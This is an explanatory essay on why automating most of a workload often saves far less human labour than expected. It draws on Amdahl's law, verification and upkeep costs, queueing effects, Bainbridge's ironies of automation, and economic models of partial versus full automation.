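# Automation's "last 20 percent": why automating most of a workload can leave much of the human effort

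## What the "last 20 percent" claim says

The "last 20 percent" is shorthand for the part of a workload that still needs people after a machine has taken over the rest. The claim is that when a machine takes over 80 percent of the work, human effort often falls by much less than 80 percent.

Suppose an office's clerks spend 100 hours a month processing 100 applications. The office installs software that finishes the 80 simplest, which used to take 45 minutes each. The other 20 have missing papers or contradictory answers and always took two hours each. If they now take three hours, because a clerk must first work out what the software has already done to them, the clerks still spend 60 hours a month on applications. Automating 80 percent of the cases has saved 40 percent of the clerks' time, about half what the manager expected. The 60 hours don't include any time for checking the 80 applications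 that the software finished.

The proportions in this example come from *The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026), a paper about automating the reviews that companies carry out before they buy or release software. Canale also worked through a larger example with 140 full-time staff, in which the software leaves people about 23 percent of reviews, which had taken about 47 percent of the original hours. Canale then varied how long the remaining reviews take, how much checking the automated ones need and how much work it takes to keep the software running. Under four sets of assumptions, the organisation needs 44, 85, 89 or 169 staff. The inputs were not measured, and the figure of 169 depends on pessimistic ones. The software finishes the same share of cases in all four, so that share alone is not enough to predict whether staff numbers will fall.

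### Three statements under one name

People use the phrase for at least three statements, and evidence for one often gets passed off as evidence for another.

People who make the "last 20 percent" claim sometimes mean that the last part of a workload is expensive to automate. Common cases resemble one another, so one program covers thousands of them, while each rare kind of case may need its own rules, data and testing. The builders pay for this, mostly before the software goes into use.

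Or they mean that the last part is expensive to do by hand. The office in the example pays for this work every month. Each hour may also become more expensive, because the remaining work requires more skill. Klein Teeselink, who studies AI and work, reports early evidence of this in socialscience.international's *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*: salaries rise in jobs where AI can do the low-expertise tasks, compared with jobs where it can do the same number of high-expertise tasks.

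The claim can also mean that most of the value arrives only when the work needs no person at all. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. If the worker has 19 other tasks that only a person can do, the firm keeps paying the worker. The same investment is worth far more when this is the only task left, because the firm then saves the whole wage. This reasoning is strongest for a single post. A large office can save money before all the work is automated. Canale notes that, if workers are interchangeable and nothing else fixes the size of the team, a post disappears each time the required hours fall by another full-time worker's hours. An office with 50 clerks that saves 40 percent of its hours could run with 30, though people would still handle every difficult file.

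The statements can be true separately. An odd old form may be so hard to automate that software fails on it for years, yet a clerk can read it in ten seconds. A clerk who must sit at a desk all night in case a difficult file arrives costs the same whether one arrives or ten, so the office saves money only when it can close the desk. The human hours left depend on the work people still do, including checking and waiting. The time engineers took to get from 90 to 99 percent is not evidence of how many hours remain.

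### Twenty percent of what?

The "20 percent" is a figure of speech. Nobody has measured a constant share that holds across workplaces, and other versions of the saying put the remainder at 10 percent or 1 percent. In *The Twenty Percent Problem*, the developer Byas-Smith ties the figure to the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the results. Byas-Smith writes that AI gets a project to 80 percent almost instantly, while the refinement at the end has not become any faster. This is one person's experience of AI projects, and the ratio is borrowed from the Pareto principle without data to support it in this case.

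A percentage also needs a unit, and here there are three candidates.

Much of the research on AI and employment counts tasks, the separate activities that make up a job, such as looking up a record or drafting a letter. Imas cites *GPTs are GPTs*, a well-known 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock. It estimated that language models could affect at least 10 percent of tasks for about 80 percent of US workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19 percent. The paper counted a task as directly "exposed" if access to a model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, so even a fully exposed task may leave a person with half the work. Imas complains that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" picture 80 percent of it disappearing.

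A case is one item that goes through the whole process, such as a call, a claim, a file or a taxi trip. Suppose each application takes ten steps and software does eight of them every time. The office has then automated 80 percent of the tasks but none of the cases, because every application still needs a clerk. Canale found a similar gap in a test with 300 invented projects that each had to pass a series of reviews. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 95 percent of the individual reviews right but got every review right in only 77 percent of projects. The two figures were 83 and 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 74 and 25 percent for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. The test measured errors rather than files sent to a person, but the arithmetic is similar because one failed step is enough for the whole case to fail.

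Employers pay for hours, which need not fall in proportion to the number of cases. The cases left to people are seldom a random sample, because organisations often sort them deliberately. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research in which the best policy gives the machine the cases it can predict with confidence and gives people the uncertain ones. If the uncertain cases also take longer, people keep a larger share of the hours than of the cases. Hours fall faster than cases, however, when the machine takes the longest ones. An office can check which will happen before it automates. Canale suggests applying the planned sorting rule to old cases with recorded times and adding up the hours of those that would still go to a person.

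The table below fixes the terms for these quantities and for the kinds of human work that surround them.

| Term | Meaning | In the example office |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | The human work that remains after a machine takes over part of a workload | 60 hours a month, before any checking |
| Case share | The fraction of cases that still need a person | 20 percent |
| Labour share | The fraction of the original human hours that those cases took before automation | 40 percent |
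| Exception | A case that the automated system cannot finish and passes to a person | An application with contradictory answers |
| Straight-through rate | The fraction of cases that the system finishes from start to end with no human involvement | 80 percent, so long as no clerk has to sign them off |
| Verification | Human checking of work that the machine has completed | Rereading a sample of the 80 finished applications |
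| Upkeep | Recurring human work to maintain, monitor and update the system | Changing the rules when the application form changes |
| Standby | Paid human time spent available in case the system needs help | A clerk on the late shift with nothing in the queue |
| Burden shifting | Moving the residue from an organisation's staff to its customers, claimants or suppliers | Making applicants track down records that clerks used to find |
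| Bottleneck | The step that limits total output however fast the other steps become | The one officer who may approve a disputed application |

### From a programmers' joke to an argument about jobs

The best-known ancestor of the claim is a joke about software schedules. In September 1985, Jon Bentley of Bell Labs filled a magazine column, *Bumper-Sticker Computer Science*, with slogans that readers had sent in. One, from his colleague Tom Cargill, said that the first 90 percent of the code takes the first 90 percent of the development time, and the remaining 10 percent takes "the other 90 percent". The shares of time add up to 180 percent, so the project takes nearly twice as long as planned. Bentley called this the "Rule of Credibility". That name did not stick, according to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, which lists the rule under its lasting name, *Ninety-Ninety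 Rule*.

Cargill's rule is about building software, so it fits the claim that the last part takes a lot of work to automate. It doesn't cover how many clerks an office needs once the program works. A slogan from Mary Shaw of Carnegie Mellon University, in the same column, suggests one reason for the overrun: less than 10 percent of the code has to do with a system's ostensible purpose, and the rest deals with data validation and other housekeeping. Neither slogan came with measurements. Bentley advised readers to take all the slogans with a grain of salt, and said of another that its point held whether the true number was 30 or 70 percent.

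Thirty years later the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri extended the idea from building software to the human work behind it. They had been studying "crowdwork", small paid tasks that programmers send to people over the internet. In November 2015 Gray described a "paradox" in a blog post about their research, Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"*. When engineers solve a problem that only people could solve before, the people who did that work lose it, but the solution creates a new problem that again needs people. Gray and Suri (2019) developed the argument in the book *Ghost Work*, where the "last mile" covers whatever people can still do and computers cannot. Each new idea for using AI moves the finish line, so they doubt that anyone can be sure of reaching it.

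Their examples show some of the hidden work that automation leaves to people. When an Uber driver's morning selfie did not match the photograph on file, perhaps because of a shaved beard, the company's software flagged the account, and a worker who might be in Hyderabad compared the two pictures under a time limit. About one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 a day, involved such a check. A woman in Houston earned about $40 in a ten-hour day judging images that social media users had flagged as offensive.

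The book gives better evidence that this work exists than of how much there is. Gray and Suri write that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans", but new tasks could appear every year and still take fewer hours than the old ones. One photo comparison per hundred rides is little work. The paradox also describes the whole economy over time. In their account, software eventually learns a given task and the workers move on to something else, so one office's exceptions could disappear without contradicting the paradox. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) goes further and models evaluation, auditing and exception handling as lasting inputs to production, while the usual view treats them as a bridge to full automation.

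A more optimistic version of the argument about the remaining work later appeared in the debate about AI and unemployment. On 5 May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience in New York that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10% of the job", and that this tenth expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei credited the argument to Imas and to Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. Amodei also appealed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that coal consumption rose when steam engines began to use coal more efficiently. Amodei had made a similar point in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, which societas.online quotes on the other 10 percent making people "highly leveraged".

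Amodei's workers are busy for a different reason from the clerks in the example office. The clerks handle the same 100 applications as before, and the hard ones take up their day. Amodei's workers spend a tenth of the old time on each piece of work and produce ten times as many pieces. On that arithmetic, automation has saved the full 90 percent of the labour per unit, and rising demand has filled the time saved. An office that receives 100 applications a month will not receive 1,000 just because its clerks have become faster. Since workers are busy in both situations, telling them apart requires knowing the human hours per finished case.

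Amodei also does not expect the remaining tenth to last. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei grants that a machine which leaves people 1 percent of the effort of making widgets could let them make 100 times as many. But Amodei argues that AI differs from earlier machines because developers find out where a model fails, collect examples of the failure and train the next model on them, often closing the gap within months. At the May event Amodei warned that the speed of AI could bring "big disruption", and in June called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that a month later Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, pointed out that no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue had all of its tasks handled by Anthropic's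 model, Claude. This count of tasks shows that some work was left for people almost everywhere in mid-2026, but not how many hours that work took.

The economist Joshua Gans answered Amodei's remark in July 2026. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, he asks what determines whether automating some of a job's tasks makes the job better or smaller. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy, give better advice and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers to do it. Gans objects to treating a job as a checklist and crossing out the automated tasks. Much depends on how the tasks fit together, and here he draws on the "O-ring" model, in which one weak step lowers the value of all the others. Much also depends on which tasks are automated. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the exceptions and the client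 conversations remain, fewer people qualify for the job, and wages may rise while employment falls.

Demand also affects employment. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day, until each becomes able to make ten. The firm dismisses nine workers if customers still want ten calculators a day, but hires more if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

Gans wants forecasts for whole occupations, which must account for demand for the product. Whether a particular piece of automation saved labour is a narrower question that records of the work can answer. Answering it requires asking the same five questions of a call centre, a hospital or a fleet of driverless taxis.

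1. What share did the machine take over, and was it a share of tasks, of cases or of hours?
2. What share of the original human hours remained, with verification, upkeep and standby added to the time spent on exceptions?
3. Why did those hours remain? Hard cases, compulsory checks and the need to keep someone available call for different remedies.
4. Who did the remaining work: the same staff, a contractor's workers somewhere else, or the customers themselves?
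5. Did the residue shrink over the following months and years, or did it stay where it was?

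## Why the remaining cases can take more than their share of the work

After the software in the example office begins handling 80 of the 100 monthly applications, the clerks still spend 60 hours on the other 20. Suppose a clerk also spends six minutes checking each application the software finishes, or 8 hours in all, and someone spends 5 hours a month updating the software's rules. The office then needs 73 hours of labour instead of 100, a saving of 27 percent from automating 80 percent of its cases.

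Part of that gap is plain arithmetic, which a computer designer worked out in the 1960s.

### The limit set by the work that stays the same

Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, doubted that computers would gain much from using many processors side by side. About 40 percent of the instructions that computers ran were housekeeping, such as managing data, that seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to five to seven times its old speed, however many processors shared the rest of the work.

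The paper contains no equations. Engineers now write the argument as a formula, Amdahl's law:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the fraction of the original time spent on the part a machine speeds up, and s is how many times as fast that part becomes. If p is 0.8 and the machine does its part ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the machine's part took no time, the speedup would be only 1/0.2, or five, because the rest of the work would still take a fifth of the original time.

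The fraction p in Amdahl's law is a share of time, not of cases. In the example office, the 80 simple applications took 60 of the 100 hours, so p is 0.6 and the maximum speedup is 2.5 times. Using the share of cases, 0.8, would wrongly give five times. The office now needs 73 hours for the same work, a speedup of about 1.4 times. It falls short of the limit because Amdahl's law assumes that the part that isn't automated takes as long as before and that the machine creates no new work.

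In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the same reasoning to people who direct AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. The part that resists speeding up is the decisions an agent cannot predict and the human work of checking and correcting. In Liang's simulations, where 30 percent of decisions are new to the agent, a more capable agent cuts human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. With either agent, doubling the size of a task roughly doubles the human effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the assumptions. It could fail if one human instruction settled many later decisions, or if agents learned during a task. Automatic tests or proofs would lower the effort per decision but leave the proportionality in place, because a person would still have to specify what the agent cannot predict.

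The computer scientist John Gustafson gave the standard reply to Amdahl in 1988. He argued that people who get more processors run larger problems on them, and that the sequential part need not grow with the problem. Upkeep can likewise stay the same as the workload grows, since an office that receives twice as many applications may need no more rule changes. But exceptions usually increase with the workload. If 100 applications produce 20 exceptions, 200 will probably produce about 40.

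### Which cases go to people

The 20 exceptions in the example had always been slow, at two hours each against 45 minutes for the others. Canale gives an exact formula for the effect of this sorting:

labour share = case share + Cov(T, e(T)) / h₀

T is the number of hours a case took before automation, e(T) is the probability that a case of that length goes to a person, and h₀ is the average number of hours per case. Cov is covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise together. Here it is positive when long cases are more likely to go to a person, negative when they are less likely to, and zero when length makes no difference.

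In the example, the average application took one hour. The average of T × e(T) is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the product of the two averages is 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Dividing this by the average of one hour still gives 0.2, so the labour share is 0.2 + 0.2, or 40 percent. If the office had sent its clerks 20 applications at random, the covariance would have been zero and the labour share 20 percent. If it had instead sent them 20 applications that lacked only a signature and took 15 minutes each, the labour share would have been 5 percent.

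The leftover cases need not be the long ones. A 60-page application may take a clerk all morning and give software no trouble. But many of the things that slow a clerk down, such as papers that contradict each other, also stop the software, which makes the covariance between handling time and being left over positive. In the staffing example, Canale simply assumed that exceptions take twice the average time.

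The formula counts only the hours the exceptions took before automation. Automation can also lengthen or shorten that time. The clerks in the example now need three hours instead of two. If the software gathered the missing papers and marked the contradiction, they might need one.

### Verification, rework and upkeep

Canale's full account adds the work that surrounds the exceptions:

hours after / hours before = (φη + (1 − φ)μ + r + b_A) / (1 + b_H)

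| Symbol | Meaning | Example office |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Labour share | 0.40 |
| η | Hours the exceptions take now, divided by the hours they took before | 1.5 |
| μ | Human hours still spent on the other cases, mostly verification, divided by their old hours | 8/60, or about 0.13 |
| r | Extra rework, as a fraction of the old case hours | 0 |
| b_A | Upkeep after automation, as a fraction of the old case hours | 0.05 |
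| b_H | Upkeep before automation, as a fraction of the old case hours | 0 |

For the example office, the top line is 0.60 + 0.08 + 0 + 0.05, or the 73 percent found above. Canale describes the equation as an accounting identity. It adds up hours correctly, but it can't be used to predict anything until someone measures its inputs.

The equation also explains why Canale's four scenarios, which use synthetic inputs for an invented organisation of 140 staff, gave such different results. The lowest result, 44 staff, assumes that exceptions take half as long as before and that the software needs no upkeep. If exceptions take as long as before and each of the organisation's nine review teams has one person's worth of upkeep, the result is 85. Exceptions account for about 33 of the additional staff and upkeep for nine.

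Verification looks small in the example because six minutes is a short check. *GDPval*, a set of professional tasks on which OpenAI compares AI models with human experts, shows how much larger it can be. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than the experts. That figure compares the time a model takes to produce a document with the time an expert takes to do the job. The paper, *GDPval* (2025), also calculates a more realistic ratio, in which an expert reviews each output and does the task by hand when the output is not good enough. With one attempt per task, the time is

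M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the expert's reviewing time, H the time the task takes by hand, and w the share of outputs that pass. On this basis GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, made the experts 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, depending on how many attempts it got. The standard was strict, since an output passed only if graders rated it better than a human expert's.

Newer models pass more often. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated from the same data that the gain would have been limited to 3.6 times even if every output had passed, because the expert would still have had to read them all. This is an example of Amdahl's law in which reviewing is the part that stays the same, so only shorter or fewer reviews can raise the limit.

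The time a review takes depends on the share of errors it must catch. Lijo uses a model from search theory in which the chance of finding an existing error rises with review time, but each further minute adds less. If a checker needs five minutes on average to find an error, the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/5). A clerk in the example office who spends six minutes on each application would then catch about 70 percent of the software's errors. Catching 90 percent would take eleven and a half minutes per application, and catching 99 percent would take 23. For 80 applications a month, review would take 15 or 31 hours instead of 8, raising the office's monthly total from 73 hours to 80 or 96. At 99 percent, the office would lose nearly all of the time it had saved.

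The office could stop checking once the software made few enough mistakes. In Lijo's model, that threshold depends on how long errors take to fix. If a missed error takes ten hours to fix later, and one found in time takes ten minutes, checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85 percent of outputs are wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the software had reached that level, clerks would have to check 352 applications and find no errors, and that is more applications than the software handles in four months.

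Skipping the checks too early makes the office look more efficient for a while. Lijo ran an experiment in which one AI model checked short company briefs that another had drafted. When the instructions gave the true error rate for the drafts, no wrong figure got past the checker. When they gave a rate ten times too low, the checker looked up seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The checker was a machine following stated costs, so the size of the effect may differ for people. Under Lijo's model, the effect should still run in the same direction, because anyone who expects fewer errors has less reason to look for them.

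Missed errors come back as rework, often months later and in another department. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) state in *Queue & AI* that AI relieves an overloaded team only if the time spent on review and expected rework is less than the time the task takes by hand. This condition does not depend on how fast the machine produces its draft.

They also found that rework can lengthen a queue even when AI still shortens the average task. Suppose a task takes exactly one hour by hand. With AI it takes a 15-minute review, but one task in 20 also needs ten hours of repair, so the average is 45 minutes. In their formula, the time a task waits before anyone starts it depends on the average of the squared task times, so a few very long jobs can increase the wait considerably. If one task arrives every two hours on average, AI raises the average wait from 30 minutes to just over two hours. If 19 tasks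 arrive every 20 hours, so that people working by hand can barely keep up, AI reduces the wait slightly, from nine and a half hours to just under nine, because the shorter average task time outweighs the effect of the long repairs.

Their model treats the team as a single worker with a single queue, which exaggerates the delay in a large team, where one long repair occupies one person while the others carry on. Another result, which applies more widely, is that a reviewer who wants to keep the work moving will reasonably check fewer outputs when the queue is long, because every minute of checking keeps other tasks waiting. An overloaded team therefore lets more errors through, and some of them come back and make the queue longer.

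Upkeep, by contrast, depends little on the number of cases. In another of Canale's invented examples, a type of review takes 24 hours per project by hand, or 120 hours for five projects a month. After automation, people spend 108 hours on the same five projects and 66 hours on upkeep, so the work takes 45 percent more labour than before. If 95 projects a month shared the same 66 hours of upkeep, the work would take 7 percent less labour than it did by hand.

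### When one odd detail stops a whole file

The calculations so far take the number of exceptions as given. Where a case has many parts, that number can be surprisingly high.

Suppose an application must meet 20 conditions, and the software can settle each of them 95 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, so that failing on one condition doesn't change the chance of failing on another, the software finishes about 36 percent of the applications (0.95²⁰). The other 64 percent need a person for at least one condition. In Liang's longer version, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task without error only 36.6 percent of the time.

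A mortgage start-up ran into this problem when it tried to automate loan approval. A former member of the company recalls that staff expected to automate at least 90 percent of approval conditions, weighted by how often each came up, and that this was about right. Yet most loans still needed a person because most had something unusual about them, such as income from alimony or a second job, a former spouse on the title, or a roof repair under way when the appraiser called. Each of these was uncommon, but any one of them was enough to prevent the company from giving the borrower a meaningful answer at once, as it had hoped to do. This is one person's recollection, without counts of loans or hours, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. If each condition can be automated 90 percent of the time and a loan has seven independent conditions, fewer than half of loans can be processed without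 a person.

Real failures are seldom independent. A borrower with an unusual job may also have unusual income, tax papers and bank statements, so the failures are concentrated in fewer files and more files go through without any. In Canale's test, invented projects each had to pass five or six reviews. If failures had been independent, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have got every review right in about 75 percent of projects, and it actually did so in 77 percent. The two figures were about 36 and 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and about 19 and 25 percent for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Multiplying the success rates for single reviews therefore slightly underestimated the share of projects with every review right for all three models.

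Gemini reached the correct decision in every review that Canale could score. All 85 of its failures concerned the quotations it had to supply as evidence, and many of these quotations had the right values in a different order from the original record. When Canale accepted such quotations, the share of projects with every review correct rose from 77 to 95 percent. Part of the compounding therefore came from a formatting rule that the organisation could relax, or that ordinary software could satisfy by copying the record. An office with many exceptions should check how many come from such rules before concluding that its cases are hard.

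### Knowing the whole file, and being there in time

The time that exceptions take depends on how much work each one requires, as well as on how many there are. In the example of the 100 applications with 20 conditions each, suppose that a clerk used to spend three minutes on every condition, or an hour per application. The software now fails on one condition in 20, which leaves 100 failures spread over 64 applications. These same 100 failures take five hours if the clerk can settle each one without looking at anything else. They take 37 hours if the clerk must first spend half an hour reading each of the 64 files, and 64 hours if the clerk has to redo the files from the beginning.

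At the mortgage start-up, people often needed the whole file because the rules depended on one another. A borrower might have to document A, B or C unless D applied, and B was an option only if E applied. Anyone handling one condition had to understand the others, which was most of the work.

Time pressure has a similar effect. If a car drives itself without trouble on 99 trips out of 100, but a person must take over within a second on the hundredth, someone has to sit ready on all 100. (Remote assistants for driverless taxis work under looser time limits, which a later section describes.) The same former member of the start-up, who offers this example, concludes that one person can look after many automated tasks if the tasks can wait and the person can take one up without knowing its full history. If either condition fails, most of the value of automation comes only when the last few percent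 of the work is automated.

Sharing attendants between services can save a lot of paid time, even if the software finishes the same number of cases. Suppose ten service desks each produce six minutes of human work an hour. If every desk must have its own attendant, the ten attendants spend nine tenths of their paid time on standby. If requests can wait a few minutes and the attendants know all ten services, two people can do the work and still be free half the time.

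Records of time spent on cases leave out the time staff spend on standby, so an office that adds up only those records will underestimate the staff time it pays for. Irregular rework has a similar effect, because a team that promises quick answers must employ enough people for the weeks with the most rework.

### What people lose when they stop practising

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described how automation can make the remaining work harder for the people who do it. She studied industrial plant operators, who watch an automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which can be an arbitrary collection of tasks.

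Operators lose skill when they no longer use it. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After months of watching a screen, the experienced operator may control the process like a beginner. The automatic system usually hands over when the plant is behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less from lack of practice. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that knowledge.

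Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand often came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over in an emergency doesn't have time to do this and has to make decisions with very little information.

Monitoring an automated system is also hard work. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone must notice when an alarm has failed. In another experiment she cites, a computer aid made the combined performance of the operators and computer worse, because the operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer's answers.

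Bainbridge's remedies take time from the working day. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Operators of the most successful automatic systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice from real events. In the example office, clerks could similarly process five of the 80 simple applications by hand each month. This would add a little over three hours of work, after subtracting the time saved by not having to check those five.

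How much of this carries over to clerks depends on time pressure. Bainbridge wrote mainly about processes that keep running while the operator thinks, and noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when no one hurries them. A clerk with a difficult file can look up the rule or ask a colleague. Clerks still lose time looking up what used to be familiar, and new clerks no longer have simple cases to learn from. But Bainbridge gives no estimate of the added hours, and neither does *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields in which technology plays a critical part. It found that technology had become faster and more reliable and that Bainbridge's ironies persisted.

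The loss is avoidable in some settings. In *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, Limoncelli warns system administrators that if they automate the easy work, the rest becomes harder and rarer, so they are out of practice when it arrives. Limoncelli then describes a team where the opposite happened, which looked after hundreds of machines in a data centre. The team wrote five tools for the steps of a repair, such as moving programs off a faulty machine and sending the technicians a description of what needed fixing. The staff used these tools for some time before writing software to run the whole sequence. That software used the tools just as the staff did, and asked for help when it met a situation it could not handle.

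After the change, alerts to the person on call fell from one or two a day to usually less than one a week, a drop of at least 85 percent. The remaining tasks also became easier to think about because there were fewer of them. The team reconsidered its most difficult recovery procedure, decided that it put customers' data at risk for little benefit, and dropped it. The number of alerts doesn't measure hours of work, and the team spent some of its time improving the tools. Still, automation in this case reduced both the number of exceptions and their difficulty.

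### When the saving becomes large

Small changes to the example office can turn a disappointing result into a very good one or a loss. The office needed 100 hours a month before it installed the software.

| Assumption | Exceptions | Verification | Upkeep | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described: 20 exceptions at three hours each | 60 | 8 | 5 | 73 |
| Exceptions take their old two hours | 40 | 8 | 5 | 53 |
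| Exceptions take one hour, because the software prepares them well | 20 | 8 | 5 | 33 |
| Ten exceptions at three hours each | 30 | 9 | 5 | 44 |
| Ten exceptions at one hour each | 10 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
| As described, but each check takes 30 minutes | 60 | 40 | 5 | 105 |

The time spent on exceptions affects the total most. Halving it saves 30 hours, compared with four for halving verification and two and a half for halving upkeep. The total falls from 73 hours to 33 across the first three rows, even though the straight-through rate stays at 80 percent. An office that wants a similar reduction should improve the handover from software to clerk as well as the software's success rate. Canale recommends giving specialists the information they need to settle the problem, since specialists who get only an error message have to start again.

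Reducing the number of exceptions may save less time than the table suggests. The ten that a better program can finish will probably be the easier ten, so the remaining cases will again be harder on average. If the harder ten had originally taken 30 of the 40 hours, they would now take 45, and the office would use 59 hours in total instead of 44.

Verification time in this office can fall only a little but could rise a lot, and any increase applies to 80 finished applications rather than 20 exceptions. Ten more minutes on each finished application adds 13 hours a month, while ten more minutes on each exception adds about three. If each check takes a little over 26 minutes, automation no longer saves any staff time, even though the software still finishes all 80 applications.

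To save 80 percent of its labour, the office could spend only 20 hours on the work. Verification and upkeep already take 13, which leaves 21 minutes for each exception, which used to take two hours. If the office received ten applications a month instead of 100 and upkeep still took 5 hours, it would spend about 12 hours on work that took ten by hand.

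## When it pays a firm to stop short of full automation

The office in the earlier example still spends 73 hours a month on applications after its software has taken over 80 of every 100. Its manager could keep buying better software, but at some point the next improvement costs more than the clerks' time it saves. Three economic models from 2026 help to locate that point, though they assign different values to the remaining human work.

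### The rising price of accuracy

Wensu Li, Neil Thompson and colleagues calculate a stopping point in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*. They study computer vision, software that recognises things in images. A more accurate system leaves less work for staff but costs more to build, so the firm has to decide how much accuracy to buy. Its total cost for a task is

total cost = [(1 − δ) + δ(1 − r)] × W + K

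W is the firm's original labour cost for the whole task, and δ is the share of staff time spent on visual judgments. The system saves a share r of that visual work and costs K to build and run. Staff still do all the non-visual work, 1 − δ, however good the system is. Both r and K rise with accuracy, so the firm should buy more accuracy until the next small improvement costs as much as the labour it saves.

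A system that is right 90 percent of the time does not necessarily save 90 percent of the work. To convert accuracy into labour, Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that one can count in yes-or-no questions. Suppose a clerk sorts documents into eight equally common types. Three good questions settle the type, because each halves the possibilities. If software narrows the choice to two equally likely types, the clerk has one question left, and the software has saved two thirds of the work. In general,

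r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the document, and H_AI is the uncertainty left after the software's prediction. H_required is the uncertainty left after a competent person has done the job, which is above zero because people make mistakes. If the clerks' usual errors amount to a fifth of a question, the software has removed 2 of the 2.8 questions of uncertainty that a clerk would remove, so r is 0.71, or 71 percent. When the software is as accurate as the staff, r equals 1, which Li and colleagues call full automation.

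The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person resolves. Li and colleagues support this with psychology experiments, starting with two from the early 1950s in which reaction times rose linearly with entropy. Office work is very different from those experiments. A clerk classifying a document may still have to read all of it, which takes the same time whether there are two possible types or eight. The formula leaves out this reading time and any checking of finished work, so it probably overstates the saving.

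Li and colleagues then trained an image-recognition model under 80 combinations of training data, model size and number of categories, to see how quickly accuracy improves. For a job with two categories, a small set-up saves 80 percent of the visual work. A set-up with four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large saves 91 percent. With 500 categories, the same expansion raises the saving from 35 to 75 percent. More spending therefore soon achieves little for simple jobs.

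How far a firm should automate also depends on how much it pays for the work. Suppose a system that saves 80 percent costs $3.5 million over five years, and one that saves 91 percent costs $4.5 million. The $3.5 million is about what Li and colleagues allow for engineers alone, and the extra $1 million is invented. The table gives the five-year total of wages and system costs for three firms whose work is entirely visual.

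| Pay for the work before automation | No AI | 80 percent system | 91 percent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3.0 million | $4.1 million | $4.8 million |
| $6 million | $6.0 million | $4.7 million | $5.0 million |
| $60 million | $60.0 million | $15.5 million | $9.9 million |

The smallest firm should not automate at all, the middle one should stop at 80 percent, and the largest should buy the better system. The extra $1 million for that system pays for itself only when wages exceed about $9 million.

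To estimate what real firms would do, Li and colleagues took 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations from the US Labor Department's catalogue. They asked 3,778 people how often workers make mistakes at these tasks. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to estimate how many separate judgements and categories each task involves, and five researchers reviewed its answers. After adding data on wages and firm sizes, they found that if every firm had to build its own system, automation would be worthwhile for 10.8 percent of visual work, measured by pay, with 8.4 points from partial automation and 2.4 from full automation. More than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, mainly because most firms are small.

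The inputs are rough. The 3,778 "domain experts" were American adults recruited online in 2023 who said they were familiar with the occupation. The engineering cost comes from a single IBM project, which built a forecasting system rather than a vision system. This cost keeps most firms from automating, so a much lower figure would change the result considerably.

### When firms share one system

Li and colleagues repeated the calculation for systems shared by many employers, such as a service bought from a supplier. If one system served everyone in the United States who does a given task, automation would be worthwhile for 99.6 percent of the pay for visual work, with full automation accounting for 95.8 percentage points of that. If systems were shared only within narrow industry groups, the figure would be 96.7 percent. Where partial automation is still an industry's best choice, the system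 does an average of 93 percent of the visual work.

These results fit poorly with the paper's conclusion that partial automation is often the lasting outcome. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce* quotes Martin Fleming, a co-author of the paper, telling a conference that full automation is limited to "a relatively small number of tasks" while partial automation is "pervasive". His description applies to firms that build their own systems. When one system serves the whole economy, the same model favours full automation almost everywhere. Li and colleagues regard that case as an upper limit because it requires a task to be much the same wherever people do it.

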